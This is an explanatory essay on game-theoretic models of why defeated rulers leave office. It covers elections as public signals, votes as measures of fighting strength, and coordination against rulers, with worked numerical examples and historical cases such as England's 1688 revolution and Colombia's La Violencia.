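# Elections as Signals of Who Would Resist: Self-Enforcing Democracy and Automated Force

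## What makes a losing ruler leave office

In a working democracy, an incumbent (the person or party in power when an election is held) can command the police and the army and still leave office after losing. Political scientists have treated this as a puzzle since the early 1990s, when Adam Przeworski described democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections." In his 1999 essay *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, he wrote that "people who have guns obey those without them." Good Authority's *why do election losers accept their losses* explains that the sitting government is the hardest case, because it controls the institutions that could keep it in power.

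According to one group of theories, the vote itself changes the ruler's prospects by showing both citizens and the ruler how much resistance the ruler would face by staying. A ruler who expects that resistance would rather leave before it comes. The theories differ on exactly what the vote shows.

Long-serving leaders in Hungary and Serbia conceded election defeats in 2026. Viktor Orbán had governed Hungary for 16 years when voters turned out in April in the largest numbers since the fall of communism. Despite real worry that he would refuse to leave, Orbán congratulated the winner, Péter Magyar, less than three hours after the polls closed, according to Michigan Public's *Hungary's Viktor Orbán concedes defeat, ending 16 years in power* (2026). In October, Aleksandar Vučić conceded to a list that grew out of student protests. He had led Serbia for 14 years with what CBS News' *Aleksandar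 Vucic concedes defeat in Serbia's parliamentary election, marking political shift* (2026) called virtually absolute power. The students won 140 of the 250 seats and Vučić's coalition won 103, according to The Citizen's *Serbia's students enter parliament after historic election* (2026).

The concessions alone don't show why Orbán and Vučić agreed to leave. Orbán had lost office in 2002 and won it back in 2010, so he may have thought he could return again. Vučić's opponents had held mass protests before the election, so he may have expected resistance if he stayed. Either man might simply have thought that losers should leave. The models are meant to show which of these reasons could be enough on its own.

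### No one to enforce the result

When two firms sign a contract, each can take the other to court, and the court can call on the police. A ruler and the citizens have no such enforcer. A court may order a defeated ruler to leave, but the officers who would carry out the order answer to that ruler. Foreign governments can impose sanctions and occasionally send troops, but an opposition party can't count on either. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) concludes that, without a third party to enforce it, a promise to hold elections must be one the ruler wants to keep.

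A democracy is self-enforcing when it is in the interest of those in power to hold elections and obey the results, even with no outside enforcer. The idea comes from Przeworski. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2017) extend the requirement to all the relevant actors in a political system, which would include generals and defeated challengers as well as the ruler.

A losing ruler who believes in democracy might leave out of conviction, and this may well be part of why rulers leave in old democracies. Fearon follows liberal theorists since Locke in not relying on leaders' virtue, because in a bitter contest almost any faction can persuade itself that keeping the other side out is right. Przeworski is also unpersuaded that voting creates a duty to accept the outcome, and wrote in 1999 that he knew of no evidence that taking part makes people comply. A lack of evidence at that time hardly refutes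 the idea, but it explains why these models are built on firmer motives than conviction or duty.

### Ten citizens and a ruler

A country of ten citizens and one ruler illustrates most of the theory. The ruler falls if at least six citizens protest on the same day. If five or fewer protest, the police arrest them all. A citizen who wants the ruler gone gets a payoff of 1 from protesting in a crowd of six or more, -2 from protesting in a smaller crowd, and 0 from staying home. Citizens who like the ruler never protest.

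Suppose for now that all ten citizens want the ruler gone, and all ten know it. Each does best by marching if everyone expects the others to march, and by staying home if everyone expects the others to stay home. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. The citizens' wishes don't determine which one occurs. This is a coordination problem, in which each person wants to act only if enough others act too, so all ten can stay home for years even though they detest the ruler.

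(The payoffs hide an assumption. Once six people are marching the ruler will fall whether or not a seventh comes, so why should the seventh bother? The example supposes that people would rather be in a winning crowd than watch one from the window. Fearon suggests that a very large protest can become safe enough to be fun, and offers Ukraine's Orange Revolution as an instance. Safety grows with numbers in grimmer settings too. Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013), in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, mention reports that Bashar Assad's regime in Syria ordered snipers to shoot ten people per protest. Ten in a crowd of fifty is a very different risk from ten in a crowd of fifty thousand.)

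If opinion is instead mixed, each citizen has a one-half chance of opposing the ruler and knows only their own opinion. Information that one person has and others cannot see, such as that opinion or how the tax office treated them last year, is called a private signal. An opponent who marches needs at least five of the other nine citizens to be opponents too, and the chance of that is one half. So even if every opponent were willing to march, the expected payoff from marching would be ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½. Nobody marches, and this time that is the only equilibrium.

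Then the country votes by secret ballot, and a clerk announces in the square that seven people voted against the ruler and three voted in favor. This tally is a public signal, meaning that everyone sees it and knows that the others see it too. The seven opponents could now march together and succeed.

Reading the number aloud makes it common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An opponent deciding whether to march has to guess what the others expect, so knowing the number privately helps little. If the clerk had instead mailed each citizen the number in a sealed letter, all ten would know that seven oppose the ruler. But an opponent who didn't know that the others got letters would expect them to stay home, and would stay home too.

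Even with common knowledge there are two equilibria, one in which the seven march and one in which they don't. People usually settle on one of them because it is a focal point, a solution that stands out to all of them. Fearon takes the idea from the strategist Thomas Schelling. In an election the obvious focal point is the legal threshold. If everyone has grown up with the rule that a ruler with less than half the vote must leave office, everyone expects a march against a ruler who stays after losing 7–3, and that expectation leads the seven to march.

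The ruler can follow the same reasoning. Suppose staying in office is worth 10 to the ruler, leaving voluntarily is worth 4 (a pension, physical safety, perhaps another run), and being removed by a crowd is worth 0. If *p* is the probability of a successful march, trying to stay is worth 10(1 − *p*), so the ruler stays when *p* is below 0.6 and leaves when it is above. *p* was 0 before the vote, but it is 1 after the 7–3 count because everyone has the majority rule in mind. The ruler concedes without anyone having to march, so to an observer the ballots alone seem to have removed the ruler.

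A focal point can select among existing equilibria, but it cannot create one. Suppose the police were better, and toppling the ruler took eight citizens. All ten would then know from the same 7–3 result that a march must fail, and the ruler could stay despite losing a fair election. In the original example, a legal majority and the number needed to win a fight are both six, but they need not match in other cases.

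A focal point can also work without carrying any information. In a later draft of their paper, Little and colleagues point out that if citizens knew everything about one another, they could obey an "election result" that was just a random number, as long as each believed that the rest would back whichever candidate the number favoured. In any realistic setting, though, people are unsure what others want and would ignore a number unrelated to how many citizens dislike the incumbent, so the tally has to carry some information.

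### What an election can make public

The news can be of several kinds, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

In the ten-citizen country, the bigger crowd wins a fight, so a tally of how many people back each side also indicates coercive strength, a side's chance of prevailing if the dispute came to force. Przeworski calls voting "flexing muscles" in this sense, and John Londregan and Andrea Vindigni have a formal model in which votes measure fighting strength. In a real country the measure is rough, because most people who vote against a ruler will never confront the police. Little and colleagues give the example of the Russian protests that followed the elections of 2011–12, in which, on high estimates, 250,000 to 300,000 people took part, about 0.2 percent of a population of over 140 million. A tally gives the number of potential protesters, but one still has to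 guess how many of them would protest.

An election can also show how well the incumbent has governed. Each voter knows something about their own wages, their clinic and the road outside, and counting the votes combines what they know. The result does not necessarily show who would win a fight. A ruler who has governed terribly may still have an army that could defeat any crowd, while a fairly good ruler may be easy to topple. Votes can reflect both voters' willingness to fight and their judgment of the government, so seven votes against the ruler might come from seven people ready to march or from seven people unhappy with the state of the road.

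Finally, an election can expose whether the incumbent has broken the rules. If the scheduled date passes without a vote, everyone notices on the same day. Openly stuffing ballot boxes has a similar effect, as does refusing to leave office after losing. People can recognize these violations without an exact vote count, and each violation gives them a moment at which to act and a reason to think that others are reacting to the same event.

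Of these, only the headcount directly measures coercive strength. Misrule and blatant cheating affect it indirectly. Misrule can make people angrier, and blatant cheating can turn some of the ruler's own supporters against him, but a citizen who learns of either still has to guess how many others will resist.

### Models that are easy to confuse

This literature has more than one explanation for why losing rulers leave office. One is that elections show who would win a revolt, but two of the best-known works argue something else.

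Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models citizens who must act together to stop a ruler from violating their rights. Two groups observe what the ruler does and decide whether to resist, and the ruler backs down only if both do. Weingast applies the result to the stability of democracy, which is presumably why the model came to count as a theory of elections, but nobody in it votes, so there is no vote count to reveal anything.

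Fearon adds elections to a game of that type. The electoral calendar and known rules serve as the signal for rebellion, because all citizens can see when the ruler suspends the vote or blatantly rigs it, and they stand ready to rebel if that happens. The tally measures the ruler's performance by combining what each citizen privately knows about how the ruler has treated them. There is no hidden number of potential rebels for it to reveal, since in Fearon's models citizens know from the start how many it takes to bring the ruler down, and all of them do better under a ruler who is accountable for results. The published version, *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2011), keeps this division between the rules and the tally. The tally still matters to revolt indirectly, because a ruler who loses and stays has visibly broken a rule.

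Other models, chiefly Londregan and Vindigni's, treat the vote tally as a measure of strength. Little and colleagues' model is similar but less direct, since the tally signals the incumbent's popularity, which citizens then use to estimate how many others would protest. Przeworski partly shares this view when he compares voting to flexing muscles, but the main argument of his 1999 essay is that losers comply because they hope to win later, which would hold even if a coin toss chose the government.

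These differences are easy to ignore while armies consist of people and large crowds can beat them. But if the ruler in the ten-citizen example had a police force of machines that all ten citizens marching together could not overcome, the threshold would in effect be eleven, and staying home would be the only equilibrium after any result, whether 7–3 or 10–0. Przeworski described a milder version of this problem in 1999. He wrote that when the ability to wage war becomes professional and technical, votes no longer indicate who would win, though they still reveal people's passions, values and interests. Automated force, meaning police and military power that machines exercise with little or no need for human soldiers to consent, would weaken the link between votes and who would win much further, because even a professional army is full of people who have votes themselves and relatives in the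 crowd.

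## Votes as a measure of fighting strength

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet wrote that people had adopted majority rule for the sake of peace, not to avoid error. They had found that authority should go where the force was, and that the smaller number should naturally give way to the larger. *Des mathématiques pour améliorer la démocratie* (Peyre, 2017) quotes the passage. In the same essay, Condorcet also proved that majorities can be good at finding the truth.

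John Londregan and Andrea Vindigni's 2006 paper *Voting as a Credible Threat* cites Condorcet and the assemblies of ancient Sparta. Spartan citizens voted by shouting, and the same men made up the army, so the quieter side learned something about how a fight would go. According to Przeworski, the British historian and politician James Bryce used the same idea to define democracy in 1921, reserving the word for countries where roughly three-fourths of the inhabitants could vote, so that citizens' physical force broadly matched their voting power.

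Przeworski and John Sprague called their 1986 history of electoral socialism *Paper Stones*, a phrase for ballots that Przeworski credits to Friedrich Engels. (*Paper Stones* also enlists Engels as a supporter of the peaceful road to socialism, a reading that *Marx and Engels's electoral strategy* disputes.)

Taken literally, this makes an election a bloodless rehearsal for a civil war, from which the losers learn not to start a real one. Przeworski adds that the winners also learn from the count how many people could resist them if they took too much or stopped holding elections. Dictators have no such count, so they need secret police to find out how many people could resist them.

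### What both sides prefer to war

Londregan and Vindigni modeled this idea. Two factions, L and R, disagree about a policy represented by a point on a line. In their worked example, L's ideal policy is −1/2 and R's is 1/2, and a faction's loss is the distance between the policy and its ideal. If the factions can't agree, they fight, and the winner imposes its ideal. L's chance of victory equals its share of all the fighters. War adds a loss of *C* for the winner and *D* for the loser to any loss from the policy. In the example, *C* is 1/8 and *D* is 1/4.

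Suppose both factions put L's chance at 1/4. If L wins a war it gets its ideal policy and pays 1/8. If it loses, it gets a policy at distance 1 and pays another 1/4. Its expected loss is therefore

1/4 × 1/8 + 3/4 × (1 + 1/4) = 31/32.

So L would accept any policy less than 31/32 away from −1/2, which means anything up to 15/32. The same calculation for R, with the chances swapped, gives an expected loss of 13/32, so R would accept anything down to 3/32. Both sides prefer every policy between 3/32 and 15/32 to war. The whole range lies on R's side of the line, as expected when R is the likely winner.

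The range is 3/8 wide, which is exactly *C* + *D*, or what the two factions together save by not fighting. Changing the odds of victory that both factions agree on moves the range along the line but doesn't change its width. Two factions that agree on the odds therefore always have some policy they both prefer to war, however lopsided the odds are.

### Overconfidence and the count

Trouble starts when each side thinks better of its own chances than the other does. Write *p*<sub>L</sub> for L's chance of victory as L sees it, and *p*<sub>R</sub> for L's chance as R sees it. The width of the range becomes

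*C* + *D* − (*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>)(1 + *D* − *C*).

With the example's costs, the range disappears once the two estimates differ by more than 1/3. If L thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning and R thinks L has only a 20 percent chance, no settlement is acceptable to both, even though both know that a war would be wasteful.

Londregan and Vindigni assume that the factions have common knowledge of neither the odds nor one another's rationality, which allows such a disagreement to last. A faction that suspects its opponents of being fools or fanatics can dismiss their confidence. If each side knew that the other was reasoning soundly from real evidence, it would treat the other's confidence as a reason to reconsider, and their estimates would tend to converge.

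Now suppose 1,500 people vote for L and 500 for R in an election. If the voters are also the fighters, L's chance of winning a fight is 3/4, and what happens next depends on whether R believes that.

| L's chance, as L sees it | L's chance, as R sees it | L accepts up to | R accepts down to | Policies both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 15/32 | 3/32 | 3/32 to 15/32 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | −3/32 | 3/32 | none |
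| 3/4 | 3/4 | −3/32 | −15/32 | −15/32 to −3/32 |

In the second row, R keeps its old estimate. L will no longer accept anything above −3/32 and R won't go below 3/32, so they fight. In the third row, R accepts what the count implies, and there is again a range of settlements both would accept, now on L's side of the line. R has learned that it would probably lose the war it was prepared to fight, though neither side's strength has changed.

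Even then, L can't impose its ideal policy of −1/2, which lies just outside the range. If L tried, R would rather fight, with its one chance in four of winning. This is a numerical example of Przeworski's warning to the winners.

### What a rigged plebiscite can still reveal

Governments also hold votes they do not intend to lose. Suppose R is in power, calls a plebiscite on its own rule, and has its own officials count the votes. Londregan and Vindigni find that even a rigged vote can inform a government, because the officials who falsify the result can still know the real one.

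In the row with no policy acceptable to both sides, suppose R's officials count 1,500 votes against the government and 500 for it, then announce the reverse. L's supporters don't believe the announcement, so they learn nothing. But R now knows that L's chance is 3/4, so it will accept anything down to −15/32. L was already willing to accept anything up to −3/32. There is again a range of policies both sides will accept, and R can quietly offer one of them while publicly claiming a landslide.

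This corrects only the government's overconfidence. If R is the stronger side and L is overconfident, the true count confirms what R already thought. L has no reason to believe any figure R publishes, so the range stays empty. An honest count that both sides trust can correct overconfidence on either side.

It also requires the opposition to turn out in a contest it can't win. Laurent-Lucchetti, Rohner and Thoenig, in *Ethnic Conflict and the Informational Dividend of Democracy* (2024), doubt that the opposition would. In their model, an autocrat faces a rival ethnic group of equal size. People who are more attached to their group are more willing both to vote for it and to fight for it, but the autocrat can't observe how attached the rival group's members are. The autocrat makes the group a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and war follows if he wrongly thinks the group is weak.

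A free election would show how strong the group is. But mobilizing voters takes effort and resources, and opposition leaders won't do it without a fair chance of taking power. They also have a reason to keep the autocrat uncertain, since an autocrat who knew exactly how much they could resist would offer them only just enough to stop them fighting. So plebiscites, referendums and opinion surveys should reveal much less than a real election.

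That seems right about organized parties. Some citizens might still vote no in a plebiscite out of anger, and the government would learn something from their votes, but it would struggle to tell a weak opposition from one that stayed home.

In the same model, fair elections under majority rule have a drawback, because the winner also learns from the votes how little the opposition will settle for. Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues offer Ghana as an example. Jerry Rawlings, who had taken power in a coup in 1981, held multiparty elections in 1992 against an opposition of uncertain strength. He won almost 60 percent of the vote, and outside observers called the contest free and fair. Inequality kept rising afterwards, and Rawlings steered electricity, water and roads to favored communities. The election may have made war less likely, but the resulting bargain was not generous.

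### Would the voters fight?

All of these results depend on a link between voting for a side and fighting for it. Londregan and Vindigni defend this link by arguing that both acts are irrational for the individual. A single voter or soldier almost never decides the outcome, so a person who weighed only private gains and losses would do neither. They argue that whatever motivates people to vote anyway also makes them "unusually prone" to volunteer for combat.

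The model works even if only some voters would fight. If one voter in fifty would, 1,500 and 500 votes correspond to 30 and 10 fighters, and L's share is still 3/4. But the fraction has to be the same on both sides, or everyone has to know how it differs.

Londregan and Vindigni draw on research into why soldiers fight. The American Civil War is useful for this because researchers can match election returns to the service records of the men from each county. The economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn studied desertion from the Union army. About 10 percent of the soldiers deserted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA researchers study social forces shaping human behavior during war*, although the army caught fewer than half of the deserters and very rarely executed anyone. Presumably, most of the men who stayed did not do so out of fear of punishment. Costa and Kahn found that ideology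 helped to keep them there, which is consistent with Londregan and Vindigni's argument, but that loyalty to the group counted twice as much. One company, for example, consisted largely of neighbors and relatives from a single county in Massachusetts. Votes give some indication of men's ideology but not of whether they would serve alongside people they knew.

*Filling the Ranks* (Kalmoe 2020) reports a more direct link to party. Compared with Democratic places, places that voted Republican sent a larger share of their men to the Union army, and those men deserted less and died more often. *Partisanship and Racial Attitudes in U.S. Civil War Enlistment* (Ramanathan and Kalmoe 2022) treats it as established that Republican partisanship raised enlistment.

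This is good evidence for half of the assumption, since people who voted for the party in power were more willing to fight its war. It doesn't show that people who voted against that party would have fought on the other side. In Democratic places, Kalmoe mostly finds reluctance to fight. He also finds that the enlistment gap between the parties widened and narrowed as partisan newspapers changed their support for the war. If party leaders can raise or lower their followers' willingness to fight after an election, the vote becomes an outdated measure of strength.

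Some of the correlation between voting and fighting also arises because fighting changed how men voted. *Let Our Ballots Secure What Our Bullets Have Won* reports that higher enlistment raised the Republican vote after the war, and that soldiers who happened to see more of their comrades killed became more Republican. Men who had fought for a cause then voted for it, so this part of the correlation does not show that voters make willing soldiers. In Kalmoe's data, soldiers in the field voted more Republican than civilians did, but White (2014), in *Emancipation, the Union Army, and the Reelection of Abraham Lincoln*, disputes the usual view that the army's huge vote for Lincoln in 1864 showed support for the party and for abolition.

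Evidence from many countries bears less directly on the assumption. Levine, Martinelli and Stoelinga's *Vote or fight* models voting and fighting as substitutes that respond to the same economic conditions, and finds support in data that begin in 1815. This evidence concerns how often countries do each, and doesn't show whether the same people would do both. Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues find that their predictions about ethnic favoritism fit a sample of up to 140 countries, but they say they lack the data to test how the strength of ethnic attachment affects war.

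*Elections and Civil War in Africa* (Cheibub and Hays 2015) explains why it is hard to check directly whether elections prevent civil wars. Governments in transition are more likely to hold elections when violence is already close, so a simple comparison can make elections look dangerous even if they help.

### When equal strength invites a fight

Chacón, Robinson and Torvik (2011), in *When is Democracy an Equilibrium?*, also assume that the side with more supporters is more likely to win a war, but they are much more pessimistic about close elections. If both parties have a good chance of winning the election, both also have a good chance of winning a war, so a close election may be when fighting is tempting. A small party facing a dominant one has little chance of winning either, and the dominant party can expect to win without a war.

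They open by comparing two former British colonies, Mauritius and Guyana. Mauritius stayed democratic after independence, while Guyana became a one-party state under Forbes Burnham. If democracy lasts when every group has a chance of winning, Guyana had the better prospects, because people of East Indian descent made up about 50 percent of its population at independence, compared with about 70 percent in Mauritius.

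In the model, elections flatten differences in support and wars exaggerate them. A party that few people like can promise voters a great deal, because it will probably never have to pay. In a war, the winner confiscates part of the income of everyone who backed the loser, so people drift away from the side they expect to lose. If a share *μ* of citizens sympathizes with a party, the model's equations imply an expected vote share of

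1/2 + (*μ* − 1/2)/3,

while its share of supporters in a war, and so its chance of winning, is

(*μ* − *k*)/(1 − 2*k*).

The value of *k* is larger when people have more to lose by backing the wrong side and when their party loyalties are weaker. A party with 40 percent of sympathies can expect about 47 percent of the vote, but if *k* is 1/4, only 30 percent of the population would side with it in a war. Anyone who treated the vote as a direct measure of strength would think the two sides were nearly equal when one was a clear favorite.

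But why can these parties end up fighting when they know the odds, if Londregan and Vindigni's factions would always find a deal? In Londregan and Vindigni's model the policy can move to match the balance of force. In Chacón and colleagues' model the winner of an election takes office and keeps the spoils, and the parties can't agree on a split that reflects their strengths. So an accurate count may not be enough. The loser also has to get something out of peace, and winner-take-all elections can fail to provide it. (If war is costly enough, democracy survives in their model at any balance of support. There is also a case in which democracy survives only when support is balanced, because otherwise the larger party would attack.)

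Chacón and colleagues then studied La Violencia, the conflict between Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives that killed between 100,000 and 200,000 people from the mid-1940s to the early 1960s. They used the 1946 presidential election, which they consider relatively clean, to measure party support in 755 municipalities, and found that partisan killings took place in about 24 percent of them from 1946 to 1950. Their index of competition runs from 0, where one party took every vote, to 1, where the parties tied. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with a rise of more than 6 percentage points in the probability of violence. The association held after they controlled for geography, literacy, earlier land conflicts and differences between departments (Colombia's provinces), but they do not claim that it proves causation.

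A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that a town that is 95 percent Liberal has hardly any Conservatives to fight, whatever people think their chances of winning are. The pattern also doesn't quite match the theory, which predicts peace in towns dominated by either party. Towns dominated by Liberals were about 14 percentage points more likely to see violence than towns dominated by Conservatives. Conservatives held the national government at the time, so a Liberal majority in a town may have overstated how strong Liberals were there. Przeworski reports the opposite tendency across countries, where democracies are more likely to fall when one party holds over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature.

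In the 1946 election, two Liberals split their party's vote and the Conservative candidate won, although the Liberals together had a majority in 65 percent of the municipalities. If votes measure fighting strength, as in Londregan and Vindigni's theory, the side with more fighters ended up in opposition.

### Supporters who are worth more than one fighter

Przeworski says votes are a proxy for the outcome of a war "if all men are equally strong (or armed)." Men usually aren't, and we can use the Londregan and Vindigni example to see how much this matters.

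Suppose R accepts the count of 1,500 to 500 but believes that each of its own supporters is worth *w* of L's in a fight. R puts L's chance of winning at 1,500/(1,500 + 500*w*). L thinks that all fighters are equal and still puts its own chance at 3/4. The range of acceptable policies disappears when R's estimate drops below 5/12, which happens once *w* passes 4.2. The two sides can therefore agree on the count and still go to war because they disagree about how much fighting strength each vote represents. A government with tanks, facing citizens with hunting rifles, could easily believe that *w* is five.

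If each R supporter really is worth nine L supporters in a fight, and everybody knows it, then both sides put L's chance of winning at 1/4, and the range is again 3/32 to 15/32. There is no war, but the policy favors R even though L won three-quarters of the vote. An inequality in weapons that everyone understands therefore preserves peace but removes the reason for the majority to get its way. This is less of a problem for Fearon's theory, because it treats the vote tally as evidence of how the ruler has governed.

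Chacón and colleagues model an army that favors one party by adding a term *b* to the formula for the chance of victory. With *k* at 1/4, a bias of ten percentage points raises the 40 percent party's chance of winning a war from 30 to 50 percent. Half of the gain comes from the army and half from people who switch to the side that now looks likelier to win. The same term could represent a force of machines loyal to one party, whose size would not be limited by how many people are willing to serve.

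Organization and willingness to take risks are harder to observe than tanks, so they leave more room for honest disagreement. People who will spend an afternoon voting may not be willing to risk their lives fighting. A large majority with mild preferences can therefore lose to a small group of zealots, or to a regiment that already has officers, radios and a habit of obeying orders. Fear also distorts the count. Bas and Stone find in *Probabilistic Democracy* that voters often reelect leaders because they are afraid of the conflict that a defeat might bring. These votes count as support for the incumbent, though the people who cast them may be the least likely to fight for him.

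The American election of 1860 went wrong in several of these ways. Lincoln won with about 40 percent of the popular vote, and the Southern states that then seceded did not dispute the count. Many Southerners expected Northerners to fight badly or not at all, but many Northern Democrats who had voted against Lincoln fought for the Union.

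## Citizens who must act together to restrain a ruler

In Weingast's 1997 game, everyone already knows who would win a fight, whereas Londregan and Vindigni's factions want to find out. Two groups of citizens could bring down the ruler if they acted together, but neither has an obvious reason to help the other.

The players are a sovereign and two groups, A and B. The sovereign moves first and may violate the rights of either group, for example by seizing its land or barring its members from office. Both groups see what the sovereign did. Each then decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to acquiesce or to challenge the sovereign, which takes effort. If both challenge, the violation fails and the sovereign loses power. If only one does, the violation stands and the challenger has wasted its effort.

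### The bystander's choice

Some illustrative numbers show where the difficulty lies. Suppose a group gets 8 when the sovereign leaves it alone. A violation costs the victim 6 and brings the sovereign only 2, because confiscation destroys much of what it takes. The sovereign gets 1 from holding office peacefully and 0 after losing it, and a challenge costs each challenger 1. If the sovereign respects both groups, the sovereign gets 1 and each group gets 8. If the sovereign violates A's rights, the payoffs to the sovereign, A and B, in that order, are:

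| | B acquiesces | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **A acquiesces** | 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 7 |
| **A challenges** | 3, 1, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |

A would challenge if B did, since 7 is much better than 2. But B gets 8 by acquiescing and 7 by challenging, whatever A does, so B acquiesces. A sees that it would be challenging alone and acquiesces too. The sovereign can predict this, and so goes ahead.

B could threaten to come to A's aid. A sovereign who believed the threat would respect both groups, and B would never have to act on it, so this is technically an equilibrium too. But the threat is a bluff, because B would lose by helping once the sovereign had abused A. If we rule out bluffs, the only equilibrium outcome is that the sovereign abuses one group and gets away with it.

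Attacking both groups at once would gain the sovereign more, but it would be riskier. Each group would do better by challenging if the other did (a payoff of 7 rather than 2) and by acquiescing if the other didn't (2 rather than 1). This is the ten citizens' coordination problem with two players, and both resistance and submission are equilibria. A sovereign who attacks one group at a time avoids the risk that both will resist.

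The sovereign can also pay for B's loyalty. If the sovereign gives B 1 out of the proceeds, the payoffs become 2 for the sovereign, 2 for A and 9 for B. The sovereign still does better than by behaving well, and B does better than it would under a sovereign who respected everyone. A and B lack a way to coordinate, and one of them may also gain from the other's loss. This is why Weingast describes the policing of rights as a coordination problem with asymmetries that citizens find hard to resolve by themselves.

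### Fear of being next

B's choice can change if the game goes on for many years and the sovereign might turn on B later. Suppose a new sovereign replaces any who falls, and A and B both challenge any violation of either group's rights as long as neither has ever failed to support the other. After any such failure, the sovereign tosses a coin each year to choose a victim, and the other group does nothing. The two would still unite against an attack on both, so the sovereign targets only one. Each group then averages 5 a year instead of 8.

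Now some sovereign violates A's rights for the first time. Challenging costs B 1 this year but saves it an average of 3 in every later year. If B values a payoff next year at *δ* times the same payoff now, it challenges when

3*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 1,

which means when *δ* is at least 1/4. A bribe of 1 doubles what B gives up by challenging and raises the threshold to 2/5. If both groups are patient enough, the sovereign expects a joint challenge and leaves them both alone, so neither has to pay for one.

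B will fight for A only if it thinks the sovereign may later target B. If B is certain that the sovereign will always target A, it has nothing to gain from A's goodwill and won't fight, however much it values the future. A sovereign who keeps one dependable partner is therefore safer than one who keeps changing favorites.

Repetition doesn't get rid of the bad outcome either. It is still an equilibrium for the ruler to abuse A every year while B looks on, or to abuse B instead. Fearon finds the same in a version with many citizens. Even when everyone can see exactly how the ruler has divided the country's resources, there is an equilibrium in which the ruler keeps everything and nobody protests.

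### A line drawn in advance

So far A and B have agreed on what a violation is, but real groups often disagree. A special tax on land may look like theft to landowners and like ordinary policy to merchants. If the landowners rise up over the tax, they will be alone, even if the merchants would have defended them against something both groups saw as a violation.

Many different lines could protect both groups, but only if each expects the other to defend the same one. A constitution or a pact between leaders can settle this beforehand by naming the acts that both groups will treat as violations. It then serves as a focal point, as the majority rule did for the ten citizens. Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* describes the foundations of political institutions in general this way, as the selection of one equilibrium in a more fundamental game. The document has no force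 of its own, and a king can always tear it up, but it changes A's guess about what B will do next.

A charter also has to offer both groups something. If it protected only A's property, B would have no reason to help defend it. Weingast (2005) observes in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that constitutions often come out of crises. One plausible reason is that a crisis may be the rare moment when both groups have recently been hurt and can easily imagine being hurt again.

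Accepting such a document can help a ruler win power. In separate work on autocrats, Myerson points out that a leader needs supporters to win, and that supporters want to be sure of their reward. A ruler with no constraints can withhold it once the rivals are beaten. Leaders who accept constitutional limits can therefore have an advantage over absolutists, because people have better reason to trust their promises.

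Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 have a half-life of sixteen years. We would expect such short lives if a constitution works only when each group believes the other will act on it. But we would also expect them if constitutional texts had very little effect, so the estimate isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

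### Whigs, Tories and James II

One of Weingast's historical cases is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The two groups are the Whigs and the Tories, who had formed over whether James, the Catholic brother of King Charles II, should inherit the throne. The Whigs tried to exclude him by law, while the Tories defended his right to succeed.

Charles dissolved Parliament in 1681 and never called another. His lawyers attacked the charters of towns where the Whigs were strong, including London, and new charters put Tories in charge. Because town governments often had a large say in who sat in Parliament, the Whigs stood to lose seats as well as local offices. The Tories, many of whom gained those offices, mostly accepted this. In 1683 the government discovered a plot by some Whigs against the king and executed several of them.

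James became king in 1685 with the Tories' support, and then turned against them. He set aside the laws that kept Catholics out of public office, dismissed Tory magistrates who wouldn't support repealing those laws, and interfered with the towns again, this time to the Tories' disadvantage. In June 1688, seven prominent men from both parties invited James's Dutch son-in-law, William of Orange, to intervene with an army. William landed in November, some of James's senior officers changed sides, and James fled to France by the end of the year.

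The Bill of Rights of 1689 begins with a list of James II's offenses. It then declares that the Crown may not legally suspend laws, raise money or keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. On Weingast's account, the settlement gave Whigs and Tories an agreed set of limits to defend. They still disagreed about much else, but each now had a better idea of which royal acts the other would resist.

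The order of events fits the game well. The king was safe while he abused one party and rewarded the other, and the Whigs who resisted alone failed. He fell after he had given both parties a reason to resist. But the Tories acted because James had attacked them, which doesn't show that they would have defended the Whigs if he had crossed a line both parties recognized. The parties also had help from William, who brought some 15,000 soldiers, and the game doesn't include a foreign army.

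The constitutional part of the claim therefore depends on what happened after 1689, which scholars dispute. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) interprets the new institutions in light of the winners' desire for secure property and an end to confiscatory government. *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development* (Murrell 2009) argues that the Bill of Rights was insignificant, and contrasts North and Weingast's emphasis on deliberate design with Friedrich Hayek's more evolutionary view of the period.

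*The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) argues that the revolution grew out of the rise of agrarian capitalism, which produced elites whose income didn't depend on the state's favor. It rejects the idea that clever institutional design solved a coordination problem between rival elites, and holds that the revolution was neither innovative nor a compromise. If this is right, the game may still describe part of what happened, but with different payoffs, because a landowner who doesn't need the king's favors is harder to bribe and might have resisted with or without a bill of rights.

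*Political and Institutional Development in England* (Koyama 2026) uses records of 750 members of the Restoration Parliament to trace how elite coalitions formed and broke up over three disputed issues. Koyama concludes that the revolution and the settlement after 1702 did less to secure property rights than to establish a solid coalition with fairly settled views on those issues. This supports Weingast's emphasis on the coalition. But Whigs and Tories who had come to agree on the main issues would have had less need for a written limit on the ruler than Weingast's theory implies.

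The American election of 1800 comes closer to showing bystanders who punish their own side. Weingast, as quoted by Econlib, writes that enough Federalist voters agreed with Thomas Jefferson that their party was using power illegitimately, and switched sides to remove President John Adams. But they risked very little by voting against Adams, so their votes are weak evidence that they would have risked more to stop him.

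### What the two groups leave out

Weingast's game leaves out some of the hardest parts of resisting a ruler. Both groups see exactly what the sovereign has done, so neither has to wonder whether a story about seized land is true or whether the other group has heard it. This assumption is reasonable for a public act like dismissing a magistrate, but less reasonable when a ruler quietly skims the budget and blames a bad harvest.

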